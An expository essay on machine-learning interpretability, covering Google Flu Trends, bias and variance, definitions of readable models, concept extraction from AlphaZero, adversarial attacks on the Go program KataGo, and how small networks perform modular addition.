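# Interpretable modelling when data outgrow the models people can understand

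## Predictive models and what it means to understand one

A predictive model uses known facts to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall or a patient's risk of dying. Engineers fit most such models to records of past cases. Those records are now often far larger than anyone could read, and the resulting models can be just as hard to follow. Interpretability researchers study two questions: what people can still find out about how such models work, and what that knowledge is good for. The second question concerns the whole predictive system, meaning the model and the procedure people follow to use its predictions. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches between 2008 and 2015, is a small and well-documented example.

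Every week the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the percentage of doctor's visits in which the patient had a flu-like illness. The number arrives about a week late, and Google's engineers wanted it sooner. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, writing from Google and the CDC, describe the method. The engineers took weekly counts of 50 million of the most common US searches and had a computer check each one against the CDC's past figures. They kept the 45 that together matched best. The combined share of these among all searches, q, then gave an estimate of the share of doctor's visits, p, through the equation

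ln(p / (1 − p)) = b · ln(q / (1 − q)),

where b is a number chosen to fit the past. (The logarithms keep the estimate between 0 and 100%.)

Nobody supplied any knowledge of flu. Searches about high-school basketball also scored well, because basketball season and flu season coincide, but they were not among the final 45. On a stretch of data the engineers held back from the fitting, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

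A new strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", arrived in the spring of 2009, and the model missed it. Flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of visits to New York City's emergency departments, while the model's estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%, according to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Google rebuilt the model that autumn with about 160 searches, but the new version later overestimated flu. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimate peaked at 10.6% nationally, against 6.1% in the CDC's data. Its peak also came three weeks late, which made the error within a single week even larger. In mid-January it exceeded six percentage points, according to Google's own analysis, reported in InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*.

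A very simple rule would have done better than Google Flu Trends. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the rule of predicting that this week's percentage will equal the CDC's figure for last week. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. This comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule used figures that the CDC had revised as late reports came in. With the figures as first released, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

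Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, judge the service more favourably. They measured both Google's estimates and the CDC's first releases against the final figures. Google's squared error was about 33 times the CDC's in 2012–13 and about 2.5 times the CDC's when that season was left out. They then corrected each estimate with the CDC's and Google's numbers from the preceding weeks. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first releases. Adding them to a forecasting model improved its forecasts in every season and in all but two regions. In 2014, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* had already reported that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels cut the error on new data by between 16.0% and 52.7%. So the searches did carry information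 about flu, and Google's mistake was to use them alone when the CDC's latest count was freely available.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude more broadly that simple rules tend to predict better where the future departs from the past in unpredictable ways. A published reply, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, objects that this confuses simplicity with adaptability. The objection seems right. The rule does well because it starts afresh from the newest figure each week, and a complicated model can do that too. Kandula and Shaman's correction was a random forest, which averages more decision trees than anyone would read, and they refitted it every week. The rule also needs the newest figure to be reasonably accurate. In Brazil, where dengue reports arrive late, *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) found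 that last week's count badly underestimates the disease, and that a model using only search data had the lowest error in most states.

### Parameters, training and size

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a function that takes an input x and returns a prediction, given some fixed numbers θ, called parameters. Training, or fitting, sets the parameters from past measurements. Newton's law of gravity is a model with one parameter, the gravitational constant, and a large neural network is a model with billions. They see no difference between the two more fundamental than size.

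An example shows why someone might want the larger model. Suppose a town's electricity demand is lowest at 15°C and rises by one megawatt for every degree hotter or colder, over a range from 0°C to 30°C. Individual readings scatter around this curve with a standard deviation of five megawatts. One engineer fits a straight line, which has two parameters. Another divides the range into 30 bands and predicts the average demand in each, which takes 30 parameters. A third uses 300 bands. The table gives each model's expected average squared error, measured from the true curve, if the readings are spread evenly over the range.

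| Readings | Straight line | 30 bands | 300 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.4 | 25.1 | too few readings to fit |
| 300 | 18.9 | 2.6 | 25.0 |
| 3,000 | 18.8 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 300,000 | 18.8 | 0.086 | 0.026 |

The straight line stops improving almost immediately as readings are added, because the best line through a V is flat. Statisticians call the remaining error bias. It comes from the form of the model, so more data does not reduce it. The bands have little bias, but with one reading in each they mostly copy the scatter. The resulting error is called variance, and here it equals 25 times the number of parameters divided by the number of readings. Adding parameters usually lowers bias and raises variance, while adding data lowers variance. The line therefore predicts better with thirty readings, and 300 bands predict better with three hundred thousand.

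A person who knew about heaters and air conditioners would beat all three engineers with the model "one megawatt per degree away from 15". This is a readable model, meaning that a person can follow its own form from inputs to output, and its error would be smaller than any entry in the table's corresponding row. *The gap* is the difference between what a predictive model has captured and what any readable model could express. In this town the gap is zero, because a short sentence can express everything the 300 bands have captured. A gap exists only where the true pattern has no short statement. The table alone can't show whether a short statement exists, so someone has to look for one.

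This argument is about the number of observations, but Google's data were large mainly in the number of variables. The engineers had 50 million candidate input variables (the quantities a model takes in) and only 1,152 CDC figures to match them against, from 128 weeks in nine regions. More weeks would have reduced the variance, whereas more candidate searches mostly added chances of a coincidental match, as happened with the basketball searches.

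### When the data change, and how to keep score

The engineers had tested their model on data they held back, which is normally good practice, but all their data came from ordinary winter seasons. Held-back data from the same ordinary years cannot reveal distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Olson and colleagues measured the decline with R², the share of variation in one series that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Between the years of fitting and live use, it fell from 0.91 to 0.64 nationally and from 0.89 to 0.03 for New York. A stricter check is external validation, a test on data from places or times not used to build the model.

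Cook and colleagues could learn much about what had gone wrong in 2009 because they could examine the model's parts separately. Searches about complications of flu, and their symptoms, made up 48% of the model's search volume. When they built estimates from single searches, those from "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures through the pandemic, while those from "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" ran well below them. They could only guess why people searched differently; perhaps people ill with flu in summer use other words. This is a small example of mechanistic understanding, which means knowing a system's parts and how they cause its behaviour, and testing that knowledge by changing the parts. It helped Google's staff explain one failure, but the replacement model still overshot three winters later.

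Sometimes the way data are measured changes. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) found that the number of zeros in their data from Google Trends, Google's public record of search volumes, jumped by 40% at the start of 2024, possibly because Google had changed its algorithm. Their forecasts of flu hospitalisations were worse with raw search data than with no search data. After they grouped related searches and removed noise and long-term trends, the search data improved the forecasts by 58% nationally and 24% at state level.

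A model can also score well when its predictions are far from the outcomes. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, so the early correlation of 0.97 was weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two patients will develop an infection and three will not, there are six pairs with one of each. A model that assigns the higher risk to the right patient in five of those pairs has an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Like correlation, the AUC can miss errors in the size of predictions, and halving every patient's predicted risk leaves it unchanged.

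### Three senses of a readable model

People mean different things when they call a model readable, and the 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates three of them.

In the strictest sense, understanding a model means being able to simulate all of it, working through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The rule about last week's flu figure easily meets this standard. A looser sense requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have a plain meaning, even if there are too many to hold in mind together. Hardly anyone besides its makers could understand Google's flu model in this way, because the company kept the searches it used secret. In the loosest sense, a person need only understand the training procedure. One can prove that fitting a straight line ends at a single best answer. Engineers can also write down every step of training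 a deep neural network, but they have no guarantee in advance that the procedure will work on a new problem.

How easy a model is to understand depends less on its type than people tend to assume. A linear model with enough inputs is harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a single coefficient can mislead. In the essay's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

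Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, add that how understandable a model is depends largely on the reader and on how much of the model the reader needs. A large decision tree, a branching series of questions, is too big to grasp whole, but a person can easily follow the one branch that applies to a given patient. Readers also make mistakes with models they can see in full. In an experiment that Sokol and Vogt cite, people asked to name the most important variable in a tree tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct.

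A model is opaque if a person can run and inspect it but can't follow how it produces its output. The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which is a simpler account of the output, made after the model is trained. The quality of the explanation is limited by its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions agree with those of the model it explains.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

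A person can read a model's mathematics and still not know whether the model is right about anything. In *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on quantitative medicine, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) therefore distinguish three properties. Interpretability, in their narrow sense, is whether people can read the mathematics. Mechanistic validity is whether the method captures a real biological process or only a statistical pattern. Interrogability is whether people can systematically probe the method's behaviour even if they cannot read the mathematics, for instance by changing one input and seeing what happens to the output.

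A model can be readable, valid or probed for failures without being the other two. The QT interval is a stretch of the heart's electrical trace that shortens as the pulse quickens, and Bazett's formula corrects for this by dividing the interval by the square root of the time between beats. Any medical student can read the formula, but its validity is in doubt because it overcorrects at high heart rates, perhaps because the QT interval does not vary with the square root of the time between beats. A simulation built from sound physiology may be valid but have too many interacting equations for anyone to follow. Researchers who probed neural networks for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays found, without being able to read the networks, that they were identifying which hospital had taken the image. A model can also be readable and valid without anyone having tested where it fails.

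Mangalam and Kiyono call the three properties independent, but a few paragraphs later they write that the other two presuppose interpretability. The X-ray case supports their first position, while Gambhir and colleagues are closer to the second. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject, and they hold that explainability requires at least some interpretability. The dispute is partly about words. A simulation can be faithful to the body even if nobody understands it, but establishing that it is faithful requires either some understanding of it or a great deal of testing.

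Their distinction between a model's structure and its subject matter is important because a mechanistic understanding of one does not guarantee a mechanistic understanding of the other. Anyone can understand the last-week rule completely and learn nothing from it about influenza, since it doesn't represent the virus, contagion or winter. An epidemiologist may know very well how flu spreads and have no idea why Google's model produced 10.6%.

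Three questions apply to any predictive system, whether it plays Go or scores loan applicants. The first is whether a readable model would do as well if someone looked for one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it usually would in high-stakes decisions, while Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that it would for skills like playing Go. The second is how people deployed the system and what they checked beforehand. The third is what partial knowledge of a mechanism, in the model or in the world, let anyone do that they could not have done without it.

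## Tic-tac-toe, Go and chess: skill that no short set of rules captures

Board games have clear rules and undisputed winners, which makes them useful for comparing skilled play with what people can write down about it. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a person can write down everything needed to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that nobody knows how to do this for Go.

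### A long tail of rules

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Lillicrap and Kording call such a skill compressible, meaning that a short description is enough to reproduce it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. People have long tried to condense good play into instructional books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording say this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail. After a player learns any small number of them, the remaining rules still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

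The tail of weaker rules matters when their value falls slowly, as two invented games illustrate. In the first, the best rule adds one point of skill and each further rule adds half as much as the one before, so the first ten rules supply 99.9% of all the skill there is. In the second, the best rule also adds one point, but the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on. The first ten rules then add 2.9 points and the next 990 add another 4.6, so a player who knew only ten rules would be hopeless against one who had absorbed a thousand.

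Lillicrap and Kording also point to the number of possible games. With 800 moves and 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games of Go, so a fact that rules out half of them hardly helps. The count is weaker evidence, because a short rule can be enough for perfect play even when the number of possible games is vast. In one example, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are more than 10²⁶⁴ ways the game can go, but a player who leaves a multiple of four counters whenever possible plays perfectly.

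Failed attempts at compression are better evidence. Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters, which is still too many for anyone to read. This shows only what people had managed by 2019. Lillicrap and Kording leave open both that someone will find a language in which programmers could write a strong Go program directly and that someone will prove this impossible. Researchers have since fully decoded a few small networks, though these had learned tasks whose rules were already known.

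### Simplicity in the training procedure

The procedure that produced a network may be easy to describe even if nobody can describe the finished network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned in much the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) outlines the method. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. After the program has played many games against itself, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

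Lillicrap and Kording think people can communicate this sort of recipe. The network's design, the quantity that training minimises and the method of adjusting the parameters fit into a few pages of code. An engineer who knows the recipe can change it and build systems for other tasks, whereas someone with only the trained parameters could do little beyond the original task. Lillicrap and Kording suggest neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn, because the result of learning may be too complicated to describe.

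Krakauer (2023), in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, makes this a general principle. Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest model that fits the facts. It works well in physics, but Krakauer thinks it fails for organisms, economies and other products of a long history, because no simple model fits them. The process that generates the model can still be simple. The logic of natural selection is the same for a bacterium and a mammal, and the same learning scheme can train a small classifier or a very large network. Krakauer calls the preference for simple generating processes "Meta-Ockham".

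Krakauer also hopes that scientists will find simple regularities inside the large models, and cites a project that trained a neural network on the dynamics of dark matter and then extracted algebraic laws from the network. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful. They write that people can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique. I think the dark-matter result is compatible with both positions, because physicists, unlike Go players, had good reason to expect a short law.

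The recipe explains how a network came about, but even a person who knows it perfectly can't explain why the network ranks one Go move above another.

### What a short description must leave out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes compressibility and applies the results to regulation. Let f be a model and g an explanation of it, where both are functions that take the same inputs and return the same kind of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. Rao counts an explanation as interpretable if its complexity is at most a threshold k, which stands for how much a person can take in.

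The "complexity gap theorem" is then as follows, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

A random function shows how severe the loss can be. If a coin toss decides the output for each combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs, the full table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. For almost every such table, the shortest exact description is about as long as the table itself, at one bit per entry.

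Now suppose a description has to get only 90% of the entries right. One description will then serve for every table that differs from it in at most a tenth of the entries. The number of such tables is about 2 to the power H × 1,048,576, where

H = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469.

Covering all possible tables therefore requires at least 2 to the power (1 − 0.469) × 1,048,576 different descriptions. Telling that many apart takes about 557,000 bits, which is 70 kilobytes, or roughly 12,000 words of plain text. Giving up a tenth of the accuracy shortens the description by less than half.

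Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions, but the proof works only for descriptions up to about 18% of the length of the whole table. Such descriptions will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao says the same of any description even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right, because someone could store the first 80% of the table in 839,000 bits, answer "yes" to everything else, and get about 90% right.

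The gap theorem is correct, but it establishes much less about real models than it might seem to, because it follows almost directly from the definitions and guarantees only one wrong input. An explanation that failed on one entry in the table above would be right 99.9999% of the time. Whether such an error matters depends on who chooses the inputs. It would hardly ever come up in a weather forecast, but an opponent in a game can steer towards it.

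Real tasks are also not random functions. The rule "answer yes if more than half the inputs are yes" fits in one sentence, even though its table has the same number of entries, 1,048,576.

The biggest problem with Kolmogorov complexity is that the length of a program is a poor measure of how hard something is for a person to understand. A short program could play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation. It would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time, so by this measure perfect Go is simple. Similarly, rerunning AlphaZero's training code with the same random seed could in principle reproduce its parameters, so the trained network's complexity is no greater than the length of the code plus the seed. A telephone directory has high complexity but is easy to understand. The strictest of the three senses of readability in *The Mythos of Model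 Interpretability* is a better measure, because it requires that a person can work through the model in a reasonable time.

This also complicates Lillicrap and Kording's account of where the complexity comes from. They argue that a trained network is hard to compress because most of its information comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. This explains image recognition well, but a program that learns Go from self-play receives almost nothing from the world except the rules. People lack a short method for playing Go well that they could carry out at the board.

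An explanation can be much shorter if it has to hold only near one input. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L when its input moves by one unit, and an error of δ is acceptable. One way to describe the whole model is to divide the input space into small cells and record a value for each. The number of cells grows roughly as L/δ raised to the number of input variables. With ten divisions per variable, two variables need 100 cells and 20 variables need 10²⁰. But within δ/L of a single input, one recorded value is enough. In the town whose electricity demand rises by one megawatt per degree above 15°C, "ten megawatts above the minimum" is accurate to within one megawatt between 24°C and 26°C.

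Rao concludes that local explanations also stay short over larger neighbourhoods, but the proof assumes that a program can return values it has never stored. We can therefore rely on local explanations being short only where the output barely changes. Go is a difficult case because a single stone can decide whether a large group survives, so an explanation of one position may be wrong about the position most similar to it.

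### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Nobody can write out everything AlphaZero learned, but researchers have extracted parts of it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But human concepts don't cover everything these networks learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a different chess network, with 270 million parameters. Concepts such as control of the centre could be recovered with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

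Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. At every step of a line, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, v, that made the dot product v · z higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones. Of the lists that did this, they chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum, so that most of its entries would be zero, and treated each resulting v as a candidate concept.

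Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong move in positions illustrating a candidate concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, this training should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

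They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, each saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no label or verbal explanation of the concept. Finally, each solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
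|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, then retreated it to e3 when a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. This apparent waste of time weakens the black king's position by drawing the pawn forward, and several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

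The scores are encouraging but don't settle what the grandmasters learned. They may only have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for strange moves all the time. A second group who studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test this possibility. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

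The statistics are also weaker than they appear. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but any set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern has a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody taught them by stating a rule. Schut and colleagues offer rough descriptions of the concepts, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that these may oversimplify. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples some of AlphaZero's skill that a short list of instructions could not convey, although they still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

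### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attack did not use its parameters.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacking program reached positions in which KataGo passed too early, while behind on points under the computer scoring rules being used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacking program lost all of the next 1,000 games.

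They trained a second program against this defended version, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

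Searching further ahead helps KataGo only a little against the second attacker. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97% of its games to this attacker. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72%.

People could understand the attack without understanding the network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Others have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody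 who had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attack had almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, which made the attack effective again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The table gives results from both groups.

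| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on rings | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | New, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on rings | Retrained, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
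| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But each defended version learned to handle the attacks it had met, and new variants still worked. In the attack without rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The newly trained attacker in the last row used rings again, and was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the version it beat.

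Human players can handle the different rings about equally well, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the defence is easy to teach to a novice. So KataGo has failed to capture one thing that people can readily explain, even though it has captured far more about Go than anyone could write down.

Researchers know only part of the cause. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer. In the 26th, it differed sharply in a few channels, which are separate maps of the board inside the network. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This links the channels to the weakness, but altering them directly and checking whether KataGo then judged rings correctly would be a stronger test.

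The network's design might also have been to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping patches and so might have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to play Go at professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. This would be a case of distribution shift, as with Google's flu model in 2009, except that here an opponent causes the shift on purpose.

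Tseng and colleagues reached this explanation mainly by elimination, and their nine-round defence is some evidence against a simple version of it. The KataGo trained in that defence played 18% of its new training games against attackers and still lost to new ones. However, it started from a network already trained through self-play, and every attacker it trained against used some form of the ring.

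## Small networks trained on known rules: modular addition and planetary orbits

Nobody knows what a complete account of KataGo would look like, so it is hard to judge how much a partial account has missed. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks on tasks whose rule they already know, so they can compare what they find inside the network with that rule.

### A network that adds on a circle

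Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add as if on a clock with 113 hours. The network takes two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, scores every possible answer c, and predicts the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

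The network is a small transformer with about 227,000 parameters. An attention layer combines information from the two inputs, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

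Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the trained parameters. The network turns numbers into angles, using w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one it does the following:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. It combines them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
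3. It scores each candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The network then adds the scores from the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6°, so 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864 and a sine of (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504, which is the point at 210.3°. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so its score is 1.

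One frequency isn't enough in practice, because 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 and scores 0.998. The table shows how the other frequencies separate the two numbers. For simplicity, it weights all five frequencies equally.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
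| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does.

Repeating patterns in the parameters had suggested this method. To test whether the network used it, the researchers turned to ablation, removing or replacing parts of the network to see what changed. They measured the loss, a penalty that is zero when the network assigns all probability to the right answer and 4.7 when it spreads probability evenly over all 113 possible answers.

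| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines of w(a+b) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

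Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network performed slightly better when only the parts named in the account were kept, and worse than guessing when they were removed. These results would be hard to explain if the account were badly wrong.

Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues track progress that the network's accuracy did not show. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would have done with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them. The sine-and-cosine method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place well before the network did well on new sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, when a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when the jump would come.

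They knew what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how neurons that only add and cut off negative values could produce the products in step 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a related network that adds modulo 59. That network averages the points for a and b. The average lies along a line at half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly around one angle, and these angles are spaced fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' outputs works like estimating the area under a curve from thin rectangles, and the area comes to two-thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and hardly has a direction, so the network then uses extra frequencies.

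Two networks can learn the same rule by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change the circuits a network learns. Even someone who knows the rule exactly can't tell from it alone how a particular network computes it, though knowing the rule helps them recognise the method when they see it.

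Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, without the tidy pattern found for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong labels for the numbers. Every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which equals 3. When the numbers are relabelled by exponent, the network's internal activity shows only a few frequencies, and its method is the one used for addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

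### From an explanation to a guarantee

Ablations test an explanation only against the changes that researchers try. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*: using the explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. If the explanation is good, the proof should take far less computation than running the network on every possible input.

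Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The network gives each number about 3.4 times the weight it would give a number one smaller, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, it puts a little over three quarters of the weight on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so it picks 21.

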